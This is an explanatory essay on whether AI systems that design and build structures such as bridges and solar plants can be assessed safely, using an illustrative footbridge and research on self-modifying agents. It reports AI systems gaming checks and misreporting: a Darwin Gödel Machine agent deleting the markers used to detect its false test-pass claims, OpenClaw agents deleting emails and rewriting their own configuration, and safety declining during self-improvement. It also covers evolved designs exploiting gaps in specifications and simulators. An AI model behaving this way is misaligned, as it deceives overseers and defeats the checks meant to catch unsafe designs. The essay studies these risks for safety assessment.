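# Safety of letting AI systems design and build physical infrastructure autonomously

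## What it means for an AI system to design and build infrastructure

An AI system designs and builds infrastructure autonomously when it works out the form of a structure, such as a bridge or a solar plant, and then directs the machines that build it, with little human help at either step. Structural engineers have used computers for calculations for decades, and factories have used robots for about as long. A single system that takes a project from a written brief to a finished structure is a newer prospect. Such a system can build a flawed design before anyone has reviewed it. Owners and regulators therefore need to know what evidence of safety to require before they let the system build, and whether any evidence could be enough if the system keeps improving itself with no fixed end point.

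Robots that build are a form of physical AI. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a robot safety laboratory, define physical AI as AI that acts directly on the physical world rather than through human intermediaries. This definition covers a system that both designs and builds but not one that only gives drawings to a human contractor, even if their drawings are the same.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

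"Autonomous" most often refers to a machine that works without an operator. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) describes excavators digging with nobody in the cab on infrastructure projects for contractors such as Sundt Construction and Zachry Construction. Bedrock, a San Francisco company, fits its equipment to existing machines. Even with nobody in the cab, either a person or an AI system could have decided where to dig and how deep.

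A system can also be autonomous in the sense that it decides the design. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025), Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues say the risk depends on how the software is used. They expect fewer errors and low risk when it alerts human engineers to possible errors, but high risk, depending on the quality of the system, when it develops the product by itself. They write mainly about machines and devices, but the distinction applies fairly easily to structures.

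The remaining sense, that a system may change itself, causes the most trouble for safety. A self-modifying system changes some of its code, model, memory or tools while in use, whereas a frozen system keeps all of them as they were when assessors examined it. Current construction robots already change quickly, but engineers test the changes. Maximo, a company that grew out of the American utility AES, makes robots that install solar panels, and PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports that it introduced four technological variations into them during one project. According to Jacobs, in *Robots just installed 100 MW of solar panels in the desert*, Maximo's engineers stress-tested robot movements in simulation before they sent updates to live sites. Self-modification would remove that step. Alt and colleagues add that a robot with access to its own hardware might alter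 its body as well as its software, and so remove a guard that its makers had relied on.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a piling machine can run all day without an operator but have no part in the design, and a design program can choose every beam of a building that people then put up by hand. Either system may or may not be able to modify itself.

### A project from brief to use

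Every project starts with a brief, written by people, in which the owner sets out what the structure is for, where it will stand, what it must carry and what it may cost. Göpfert and colleagues point to early research on language models that draw requirements out of users. They also warn that some requirements seem so obvious to people, and are so hard to express, that an automated designer may never consider them.

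Software already does a good deal of design work. The startup All3 sells a process that combines design software, a robotic factory and an on-site assembly robot. All3 (2026) reports that generating a coordinated building model takes days rather than months. Its chief executive told The Infinite Loop, a publication of the technology vendor Nebius, that each design has to suit the plot, the regulations and the limits of current robots (*AI is moving onto the construction site*). Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that the software has processed over 100,000 square metres of residential projects, but this figure measures drawings and gives little information about buildings. Human designers may also remain in the lead. The architects Tchoban Voss designed a housing project in Berlin with support from All3's platform, according to wallstreet-online's *All3 kooperiert mit BHN Karlshorst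 Living für erstes Wohnprojekt in Berlin*.

Someone then has to check the design. Programs calculate stresses and movements, and agents built on language models can now set up some of those calculations, but engineers choose which cases matter and judge the results. Göpfert and colleagues expect engineers to do less of this work because, as automated designs contain fewer errors, people will probably check them less carefully. People then become less likely to notice each error that remains. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, also makes errors easier to miss.

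People decide whether to approve the work. A public authority commonly has to permit it, and in many places a licensed engineer has to take legal responsibility for it. None of All3's three technologies covers this stage. According to Biznis Kurir's *Roboti iz Srbije od sledeće godine grade po Nemačkoj*, the company says it is starting in Germany partly because it considers the country's strict building rules a good test before it moves to other European markets.

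Fabrication suits robots better than on-site construction does because a factory is a controlled environment. All3's factory makes custom timber components from the building model. Charge Robotics brings a portable assembly line to the site. According to MIT News, the line assembles 40-foot sections of a solar farm, each weighing about 800 pounds, and a robotic vehicle carries them to their final positions. The system automates all the mechanical installation except driving the steel piles that support the sections.

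Another company, Built Robotics, has machines driving piles at the largest scale now on show. *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reports on the site, a solar project in Louisiana that will help power Hyperion, the data centre that Meta is building there. Built Robotics equips heavy plant with cameras, sensors, satellite positioning and software. *Meta отправила в болота Луизианы 65-тонных роботов на постройку солнечной электростанции* (ServerNews) reports that ten of its machines drive nearly 1,000 piles a day and do more than half of the piling on the site. Each pile is about 4.3 metres long and weighs about 91 kilograms.

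People do less of the work at Hyperion than on an ordinary site. The machines run inside areas that people have marked out. They can work for more than 12 hours at a stretch, at night, and when the risk of lightning sends crews away, while supervisors follow the operation from a safe place. HuffPost's *Robots de 72 toneladas ya clavan vigas de acero completamente solos* reports that Built Robotics calls the new job "robot foreman". The foreman plans the work, maintains the machines and keeps them supplied with fuel and steel. Built Robotics does not work directly for Meta, so the chain of responsibility is longer than the headlines suggest. JawaPos' *Robot Konstruksi Otonom Percepat Pembangunan Infrastruktur Surya Penopang Data Center AI* (2026) places the company among the contractors on the supporting energy works.

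Other machines in use also do one job each. In March 2026, Maximo finished installing 100 megawatts of panels at AES's Bellefield complex in California, using four robots in parallel alongside human crews. Its chief commercial officer told PV Tech that most field deployments are still small tests, often with one robot and at most about a thousand panels. SAGA Space Architects' *From prototypes to Europe’s largest 3D-printed housing project* records the completion of 36 student homes with 3D-printed structures in Denmark. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, writes that small machines doing repetitive tasks have had the most success for years, but that this is beginning to change; the investor SoftBank had just backed Gravis Robotics in a $200 million deal.

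All3's planned housing project in the German city of Koblenz would come closer to a design-and-build system than any of these. Work is to begin in early 2027 with Mantis, a four-legged robot that can carry up to 100 kilograms and reach four metres. The Infinite Loop by Nebius notes that some human labour will still be necessary. The date and scope are uncertain. In August 2026 All3 described a single robot that operates autonomously and a new twelve-month research project to make two or more work together. It also said that its first building had yet to break ground. The Berlin project was due to be complete by the middle of 2026, so that schedule appears to have slipped. All3 does have a four-storey test building in Belgrade, which All3 (2026) dates to autumn 2025.

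The University of Stuttgart will start two three-year research projects in November 2026, each with about €4 million of European funding, according to Infobae's *En Alemania ya planean usar enjambres de robots para reemplazar a obreros* (2026). In the first, cranes will bring timber modules roughly into position and mobile robots will do the precise assembly, after a rehearsal in simulation. In the second, identical robots will assemble lightweight frames without a central controller.

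At handover, the builder has to show that the structure matches the approved design. Buildots, an Israeli company, compares camera and laser scans of a site with the design model and schedule so that managers can track progress. All3's new research project includes a similar comparison in real time. These tools find differences, but a person still decides whether they matter and whether to accept the work. After handover, the owner must inspect, repair and sometimes alter the structure, often for decades. Alt and colleagues raise a concern relevant to this stage, that people lose the practical understanding they need to maintain or control a process when machines take it over.

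### The case for autonomy

Alt and colleagues make the broad case that the supply and cost of human labour would no longer limit what a society can build, and that machines would do the dangerous and monotonous jobs. Builders make narrower claims, which are easier to examine.

Jacobs calls construction one of the most labour-constrained sectors in the United States, and data centres' demand for power adds to the pressure. Built Robotics estimates that an ordinary crew at Hyperion would need three to four times as many workers for the same output. A customer's time study, which the company's chief executive described to theCUBE, found a smaller gain of twice as many piles per hour of labour. Maximo reports up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. All these figures reach the public through the companies that sell the machines. A doubling seems the safer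 figure to plan with, since two firms report it for different tasks.

There is less evidence on cost and speed. All3 expects projects to take up to 50 percent less time. In August 2026 it put the cost savings at "up to 10%", and two weeks later at "up to 30%". Both figures are targets, and the company had not yet finished a customer's building that could confirm either. A buyer should probably treat the savings as unknown for now.

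Safety may be the best argument for using robots in construction, because the work is so dangerous without them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) recorded 5,070 deaths at work in the United States. Construction accounted for 1,034 of them, about one in five, according to Construction Dive. In Great Britain, the national workplace regulator, HSE, counted 25 construction deaths among 126 workplace deaths in 2025/26, more than in any other industry. People are also hurt or killed when safer methods are delayed, and anyone deciding against a machine should weigh that harm.

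The number of these deaths a machine could prevent depends on the task it takes over. Blattner, which builds solar plants, had used Built Robotics' machines on five projects by September 2025 and gives safety as its reason. RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025) reports its vice president for solar as saying that the machines remove the risks of pile driving for people on site. That is plausible, since workers otherwise stand beside the pile and take part of its weight. But falls, slips and trips caused 370 of the 1,032 American deaths, more than a third, and a machine that drives piles into level ground does little to prevent falls. Heavy machines are also a hazard themselves. Across all American industries, 213 workers died in 2024 after running powered equipment struck, caught or crushed them. Finding out whether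 autonomous machines lower that number by keeping people away, or raise it by putting more heavy equipment on site, would require injury records from comparable sites.

These counts also include only workers' deaths. A faulty design can kill members of the public years after construction ends, and using less labour on site does not affect that risk.

### The illustrative footbridge

Suppose a town wants a steel footbridge over a two-lane road and intends to leave the work to a design-and-build system. All figures here are illustrative. The bridge spans 40 metres between two piled supports, and its deck is 3 metres wide. The brief requires it to carry a dense crowd weighing 5 kilonewtons per square metre, or 5 × 3 × 40 = 600 kilonewtons in total, the weight of about 61 tonnes. Under that load, the middle of the span may sag by no more than 160 millimetres.

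The design part of the system proposes a layout of steel members and passes it to a physics engine, a program that calculates how a structure responds to loads. It repeats this many thousands of times and keeps the lightest layout that satisfies the brief. Its objective, the measurable quantity it minimises, is the mass of steel. The construction part turns the chosen layout into instructions for a piling machine, a robotic welding line and a crane that lifts the span across the road during a night closure.

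A search for a lighter bridge ends when further attempts no longer find one. An open-ended search has no fixed goal and keeps producing new kinds of results. It might go from trusses to arches, and then to forms that no engineer has built, keeping each design because it differs from the last. A system can run an open-ended search without modifying itself, for as long as its owner pays for the computing, and it can also rewrite its own code while pursuing one fixed target. Systems that combine open-ended search with self-modification are the hardest to assess.

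Assessors check whether a design meets its specification, which engineers call verification, and whether the specification was right in the first place, which they call validation. The footbridge shows how much the two results can differ. Suppose the winning layout weighs 35 tonnes, is strong enough, and sags by 136 millimetres under the crowd, where the limit is 160. It passes verification, and its margin, the distance to the limit as a share of the limit, is (160 − 136) / 160, or 15 percent.

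Now consider people walking across. For a span that rests freely on its two ends, the number of natural up-and-down vibrations per second is

f = (π / 2L²) × √(EI / m)

where L is the span, EI the bending stiffness and m the mass per metre. The sag under the crowd fixes the stiffness at about 3.7 × 10⁹ newton square metres, and 35 tonnes over 40 metres is 875 kilograms per metre. The formula then gives f ≈ 2.0 vibrations per second. People walk at about two steps per second, so ordinary footsteps would keep pushing the bridge in time with its own motion, and it would bounce. The brief had not mentioned vibration, presumably because nobody wants a bridge that bounces and nobody thought to say so. It is a latent requirement of the kind that Göpfert and colleagues describe. Running the strength and sag calculations again, with greater precision, would only confirm the pass.

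Evidence of both kinds goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the footbridge, the main claim might be that this version of the system, with these machines and supervisors, is safe enough to design and erect one 40-metre steel span over this road. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the crane cannot swing a load over open traffic, and each would need tests or calculations behind it. The main claim covers only one version of the system, so if the system retrains its model on the crane's sensor records after the first lift, somebody has to show that the earlier test results hold for the new version.

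## Whether the system may keep changing itself

The argument against letting a continually self-improving system build anything is that assessors must reassess a design-and-build system after every change, so they could never finish assessing one that keeps changing. Assessors clear a system by predicting how it will behave, but an open-ended system keeps producing results they could not have predicted. Their clearance may therefore fail to cover what the system does later, and an owner should not rely on that clearance, because a failed bridge can kill people.

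How far this argument applies depends on what changes, when the changes stop and who controls the checks. A town that wants one footbridge can avoid most of the difficulty, unlike a company that wants its machines to keep learning at every site.

### The formal argument

A group at Google DeepMind, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer. The system produces a series of artifacts, which here would be bridge designs. The observer studies them and tries to predict the ones to come. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error when, having seen the designs up to time t, they predict the design that appears at a later time T. E[…] stands for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if

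for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, suppose the observer stops learning at time t. Whichever later design one picks, a still later design will be harder for that observer to predict. The system is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is learnable if an observer who has seen more of its designs can better predict any given future design. It is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. A television showing random noise is not novel, because the viewer soon knows all there is to know about the noise. If somebody keeps switching it to unrelated channels, the picture stays new, but the system is not learnable because the earlier channels do not help the viewer predict the next one.

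Suppose an engineer has studied the first ten footbridge designs, all of them trusses, and predicts the types of later ones. The error in each prediction is measured as surprise, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the engineer gave to the type that appeared. The engineer gives the eleventh design's type a probability of 1/2, so the surprise is 1 bit. Without further study, the engineer gives the hundredth design's type only 1/8, so the surprise is 3 bits. The increase from 1 bit to 3 is novelty. A colleague who has studied the first fifty designs gives the hundredth design's type a probability of 1/4, so the surprise is 2 bits. The reduction from 3 bits to 2 is learnability.

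To get from surprise to safety, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that wants safety research to come before the deployment of open-ended agents, add a measure of harm. Let h(A) be the harm that a design A causes and M_t what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk is then

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

and a design is acceptable if this risk is no greater than a threshold ε. Certification fails over time if

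there are times t < t′ < t* such that R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

The design at t′ passes, but a later one from the same system exceeds the limit. Sheth and colleagues conclude that the safety of such a system has to be assessed repeatedly, and they give a parallel condition for alignment, the fit between what a system does and what people value.

The argument is weak where it infers danger from novelty, because novelty makes later designs harder to predict but not more harmful. A system could keep surprising engineers with new railing patterns forever without any railing failing. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply the failure condition for alignment. They cannot imply harm either, because neither definition includes harm. The formulas therefore show that a certificate can expire, but not how likely this is.

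A second difficulty is that the failure condition uses the same knowledge, M_t, for both designs. Taken literally, it describes a case where an assessor could already tell at time t that the later design would be too risky. A bridge owner has more to fear from a later design that looks acceptable on today's knowledge but is too risky. Learnability helps somewhat, because assessors who keep studying the system get better at predicting it. That favours reassessing the system repeatedly over banning it.

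Unassessed changes can add up to a substantial risk even if each one is probably harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that each change the system makes to itself has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging some behaviour that safety depends on, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one such fault is then about 0.5 percent after 5 changes and about 39 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) after 500.

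Sheth and colleagues also collect incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on its user's behalf. One OpenClaw agent was told to ask before acting, but lost this instruction when software shortened its overfull working memory. It began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's own configuration file, and its users noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. These incidents are anecdotes and did not involve construction, but they show that a system's instructions can change. Sheth and colleagues add that investigators may find it hard to recreate the state that such a system was in when it produced a given result, which an engineer investigating a cracked weld would want to do.

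The argument does not apply to every AI system. Hughes and colleagues say today's large models are not open-ended, because developers train them on fixed datasets, and an observer who had learned the dataset would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. Sheth and colleagues place agents that keep memories or rewrite their tools between these models and fully open-ended systems, and expect such agents to have milder forms of the problems that fully open-ended systems have.

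### How the results part from the intention

Surprise would matter less if people could rely on the system's goals to match their own. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels of goals in an open-ended search. The ideal objective is what the people running the search hope to get, including that nobody comes to harm. The explicit incentives are the pressures they program into the search. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also develop agent incentives, which are what they pursue in practice.

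The explicit incentives can differ from the ideal objective because people specify them incompletely. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might learn to puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt indefinitely. Open-ended search makes the problem worse because its incentives are usually an indirect guess about which conditions will lead to good results. An ordinary optimiser for the footbridge minimises the weight of steel, which is at least something the town cares about. An open-ended search might reward a layout for being unlike earlier ones, as long as it passes the strength and sag tests. The illustrative bridge that bounces underfoot would score well on either measure.

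Agent incentives can then differ from the explicit ones. Ecoffet and colleagues give human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and people acquired desires that served those ends, such as hunger and sexual desire. Those desires remained when the surroundings changed, so hunger now contributes to obesity where food is plentiful, and people use birth control to have sex without reproducing. Similarly, if thick plates had always passed during a design agent's training, it might keep choosing them for a bridge whose foundations cannot take the weight.

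Ecoffet and colleagues do not regard every such departure as a failure. They argue that much of what people value, including justice and creativity, exists because humans came to pursue more than reproduction. An open-ended search might likewise produce its best results through agents that come to pursue more than the search rewards, which conflicts with the usual AI safety aim of keeping a system to its stated goal. This is a serious point for a long-term research programme, but a town buying a footbridge wants the system to follow the brief and has little to gain from an agent that develops its own aims.

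### Accepting a change by proof or by score

A self-modifying system needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict one for his Gödel machine, a theoretical program. According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), the program accepts a change to itself when it can prove that the change raises its expected utility, the average value of the results by its own measure. If every change comes with a valid proof, the program cannot get worse by that measure.

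Nobody can use this rule for most real changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) says that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. It points out that a new testing tool may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on its model's training and the task. In construction, a proof about a bridge would also have to start from assumptions about the steel, the ground and the machines, any of which may be false. The proof would cover only the utility that somebody had written down. If that utility were low weight, a proof that a rewritten program finds lighter trusses could be valid even though the bridge bounces.

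The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and some code that lets the model run commands and edit files. Only the code changes, while the model stays frozen. In each round the machine picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The parent examines records of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The machine then gives the new agent ten programming tasks, and up to 200 if it does well. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

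After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a standard set of software repair problems, up from 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements did not depend on one model. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. The machine also did better than a version with no archive and a version in which the agent making the changes stayed the same.

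A further experiment is more relevant to safety. When the model had a long record to read, it sometimes wrote that a set of tests had all passed, although it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. To measure success, they had the agent's code put special markers in the record whenever a tool actually ran. If the model copied those markers into its own text, the scoring program could detect that it was imitating a tool.

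One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another reached the full 2.0 after only two changes because it had deleted the code that wrote the markers the scoring program used to detect false reports. It did this despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, and the false reports continued.

The precautions in this experiment were reasonable. The agents could not see the scoring functions while they modified themselves, and cheating was more common when they could. They also could not change the process that selected parents and maintained the archive. But the scoring program relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. An independent weld inspector who read only the welding robot's log would have the same problem. The experiment was a single run scored on three tasks, so we can't estimate from it how often such cheating occurs. It does show that an independent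 checker is not enough if the system being checked produces the evidence.

Later systems leave less of the process fixed. In *Hyperagents* (2026), which builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can also rewrite the part of itself that generates new versions, and the method extends to any task that a computer can carry out. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate the value from test scores, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it is working on a task, so no assessor could examine those changes before the agent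 used them.

### Experiments on agents that change themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents become less safe as they improve. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that causes unintended harm. The experiments change an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps it follows).

To test memory, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent repair software for three rounds and keep a summary of the strategies it found. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without these notes. To test workflow, they had an optimiser rearrange the agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve its score on harmless programming exercises, then made the same kind of harmful requests. In each case they also tried a simple remedy, a sentence or two telling the agent to treat its memories as reference only, or to pay attention to safety.

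| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The optimised workflow made three attempts at a task and picked the best answer. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request does more harm. A reviewer reading the new workflow would probably still have approved it, because it looked harmless.

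Agents also did poorly in the tool experiments. In 25 cases, they first made a tool for a harmless task and then met a similar task with a hidden hazard. On average, they behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of these cases. When Shao and colleagues offered agents public code containing malicious parts, the most cautious model refused only 7.28 percent of the time. An explicit warning raised that rate to 69.0 percent.

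Models that trained themselves became less safe gradually over 200 steps, whereas a customer-service agent that learned from memory behaved steadily until about its sixtieth round of conversations and then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and begun to treat refunds as the way to please customers. Occasional inspections can track a gradual decline, but they may miss a sudden one until it has done damage.

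Several papers report that self-improvement can make AI systems less safe. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from three families refused 96 to 99 percent of harmful requests at first, but only about 70 to 75 percent after 500 steps of self-improvement, with most of the decline in the first 200. *SEABench* (2026) compares self-improving agents with unchanged ones under conditions chosen to provoke failures. The self-improving agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent), compared with 833 of 3,435 (24 percent) for the unchanged ones. Self-improvement also raised the share of tasks completed in all but one combination of model and changed component, so an owner who looked only at output would see progress. One cause, described in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), is that an agent can succeed by an unsafe method and save that method as a skill for later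 use.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool experiments on eleven newer models, with mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers in the customer-service cases until it received memories of past successes, and then all its answers were unsafe. A safety reminder made no difference there, although it removed the problem in the sales cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, with or without memories, so memory does not always make an agent unsafe. But the same model accepted malicious code in 86 percent of the cases where it had the chance. A reminder cut that to 3 percent but did not change how often the model reused its own unsafe tools.

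Liu and colleagues found a case in which self-modification seemed to make agents more resistant to attack. They let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own configuration files. They then gave one of the rewritten files to four models and attacked each with instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and the success rate against one fell from 53 to 33 percent. A likely reason is that 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety. Because what an agent learns depends on what it encounters, an agent working on a construction project that is behind schedule could learn to be less cautious.

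These experiments measure refunds, insecure software and harmful requests, not bridge building, and they often use few cases and another language model as the judge. For construction, they support only the limited conclusion that improving an agent at its task can change behaviour that nobody was trying to change, and that people find out only if they test for it. For example, a system that learns to lift bridge spans faster might also start waiting less time for the wind to drop.

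### The objection that one need only check the bridge

The best reply to the formal argument is that a bridge does not evolve. Once the design is final, engineers can calculate its strength and stiffness from the drawings, whether a person, a frozen system or an open-ended search produced them. The town therefore needs to know only that R_t(A) ≤ ε for one design A, not that every design the system will ever produce is safe.

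The owner can let the system change itself freely during the design search if the search ends before building starts and the site receives exactly the design that the engineers checked. The acceptance authority, the person or program with sole power to approve a design, must also be outside the system and collect its own evidence. This arrangement is still only as safe as the check, which can miss a requirement that nobody wrote down or rely on a simulator whose errors the optimiser has exploited.

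Automated checking stops working if the system can change its own checker. A design-and-build system might retrain its physics engine on records from earlier projects. If the engine began to slightly overestimate how well designs would perform, the system would find more designs that passed and its score would improve, so no one could detect the error from the score.

Nor does checking the finished bridge cover the way in which machines put it up. The illustrative span weighs 35 tonnes and is 40 metres long, so its own weight is w ≈ 8.6 kilonewtons per metre. Resting on its two ends, it sags, and the bending moment in the middle is

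wL²/8 = 8.6 × 40² / 8 ≈ 1,700 kilonewton metres.

Now suppose that the system learns to save time by attaching the crane's slings close together near the middle. Each half of the span then extends 20 metres beyond the slings with no other support, and the moment is about w(L/2)²/2, which is the same 1,700 kilonewton metres in the opposite direction. The bridge's own weight stretches the bottom members once it is finished, but during this lift it compresses them. Slender steel that is strong in tension can buckle when compressed, and any buckling would happen above the road. An engineer who had approved only the finished bridge would not have checked this case.

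The objection also fails for a structure that the system goes on adjusting after it opens. Suppose that the system cures the bounce by fitting a powered damper, a weight that a motor moves against the vibration, and keeps retuning its controls. If the controls get the timing wrong, the motor pushes with the vibration and makes it grow. At the bridge's natural frequency, the acceleration in the middle eventually reaches

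a = F / (2ζM),

where F is the force of the motor, ζ the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the bridge loses vibration by itself, and M the mass that takes part in the motion, about half the weight of the span. With illustrative values of F = 1,000 newtons, ζ = 0.005 and M = 17,500 kilograms, the acceleration is 5.7 metres per second squared, more than half that of gravity. It would take about a minute to build up. The steelwork could be exactly as approved and the bridge still dangerous to walk on.

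This example also suggests a remedy, which is to put a physical limit on the motor that the system cannot alter. If the motor cannot push harder than 100 newtons, the same mistake produces an acceleration of only 0.57 metres per second squared. The limit protects people even when the software is wrong, though a weaker motor will also do less to stop the bounce. The safety check then has to cover the worst the system could do within the limit, without predicting what the system will learn.

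### Whether major advances need open-endedness

Restricting self-improvement may limit what a system can do, including for safety. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system must be open-ended to become superhuman across a wide range of tasks, because it would have to create and test new knowledge, as scientists do, and cannot get all of that from a fixed collection of human data. They think open-endedness is also necessary for safety, since people will need new solutions to manage the risks of powerful AI.

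There is some evidence that open-ended search finds solutions that directed search misses. Hughes and colleagues describe POET, a program that simultaneously develops simulated agents and the terrains they must cross. By moving agents between terrains, it produced some that could cross terrain where direct training had failed. Similarly, the ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent include two versions that scored worse than their parents, which a search that kept only improvements would have discarded.

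This argument supports open-ended research, but it hardly applies to work on a construction site. Open-ended searches need enormous numbers of attempts. Sheth and colleagues cite FunSearch, a program that needed around a million iterations to find a better method for packing items into bins. Nobody can build a million trial bridges, so the search has to run in simulation, and people can take one design from it and check it. They can also stop the search. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on simulated tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month.

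Sheth and colleagues take a similar position. They want tighter limits on exploration in robotics and other fields where mistakes are serious, until oversight has improved. They do not want to restrict open-ended research in general, and they think weaker guarantees may be enough for art or games. Some critics reply that such limits will either fail or remove the benefits of exploration. Limiting exploration on site but not in simulation preserves most of those benefits.

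### Frozen, reassessed or changing on site

An owner has three main options. The system can stay unchanged while it is in service, its developers can improve it offline and have each new release assessed before it is used, or it can keep changing while it builds.

A frozen system is the easiest to assess, because test results stay valid and investigators can rerun the version that made a mistake. It can still respond to the site. A piling machine that reduces its force in soft ground is following a fixed rule, and it would be modifying itself only if it rewrote that rule. Freezing has to include the memory, because stored experience can change a system's behavior even when the model stays the same. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) isolates this effect by keeping the model fixed while the agent gathers experience. In the memory experiment of Shao and colleagues,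 the refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points without any change to the model. A supplier who calls a system frozen because its model is frozen may therefore be leaving out the memory. The drawback of freezing is that known faults stay in place, and some of them may endanger people.

Developers can fix known faults by improving the system offline. They can use records from finished projects, try out changes in simulation and withdraw a release that turns out badly. Maximo does a modest version of this when it tests robot movements in simulation before sending updates to its solar sites. Assessors also gain experience with each release. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how far each new result of an open-ended system may differ from the one before. Developers could limit releases in the same way, which would make each reassessment smaller. However, every release takes time and money,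 and a supplier under pressure will be tempted to describe a large change as small.

A system that changes on site adapts fastest. This could be useful where conditions vary greatly and waiting is dangerous, such as when machines are propping up a damaged building, or on a fenced test field where a mistake would damage only steel. European machinery law already has a term for this, "self-evolving behaviour". But this option is exposed to every problem described above. Safety can drop suddenly, reminders restore only part of it, and an agent may interfere with the evidence that would reveal the drop. Sheth and colleagues also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety worsens the third. They assert this more than they prove it, but it fits a building site, where nobody has time to check a method that is used an hour after it is invented.

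For the footbridge, it is probably best to improve the system between projects and freeze it during each one. The search for a layout can be as open-ended as the town will pay for, provided it ends before the engineers start their check. Once the first pile goes in, the system should be able to change only settings whose worst effects the engineers have already calculated, and only within limits it cannot change.

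## How optimised designs mislead the tests they are selected by

Ending the search before the engineers check the winning design helps only if they can find its flaws. This is harder than finding flaws in one person's design, because the optimiser has tried thousands of layouts against a test and kept the one that scored best. A layout can score well because it is good, but also because it exploits a gap in the test, depends on the test's conditions or benefits from its errors. Even a correct score may apply only to a perfectly straight structure, which nobody can build.

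### Gaps in the specification and errors in the simulator

A design games its specification when it scores well on the stated objective in a way that the people who set the objective did not want. Researchers in digital evolution have encountered this problem for decades. Their programs make random changes to a set of designs, score the results and breed the next set from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, selected from 90 submissions.

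In some of these accounts, the specification had a gap. One program designed a lens system that met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as two families of solutions from an earlier optimiser, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Another program had to repair faulty sorting software and produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In a third case, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers. The scoring program then gave every candidate full marks, so one bad design can spoil the scores of a whole batch.

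In other accounts the simulator was wrong. In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to write control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions braked so violently that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store, and it stored zero instead. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so the simulator gave the violent braking a perfect score.

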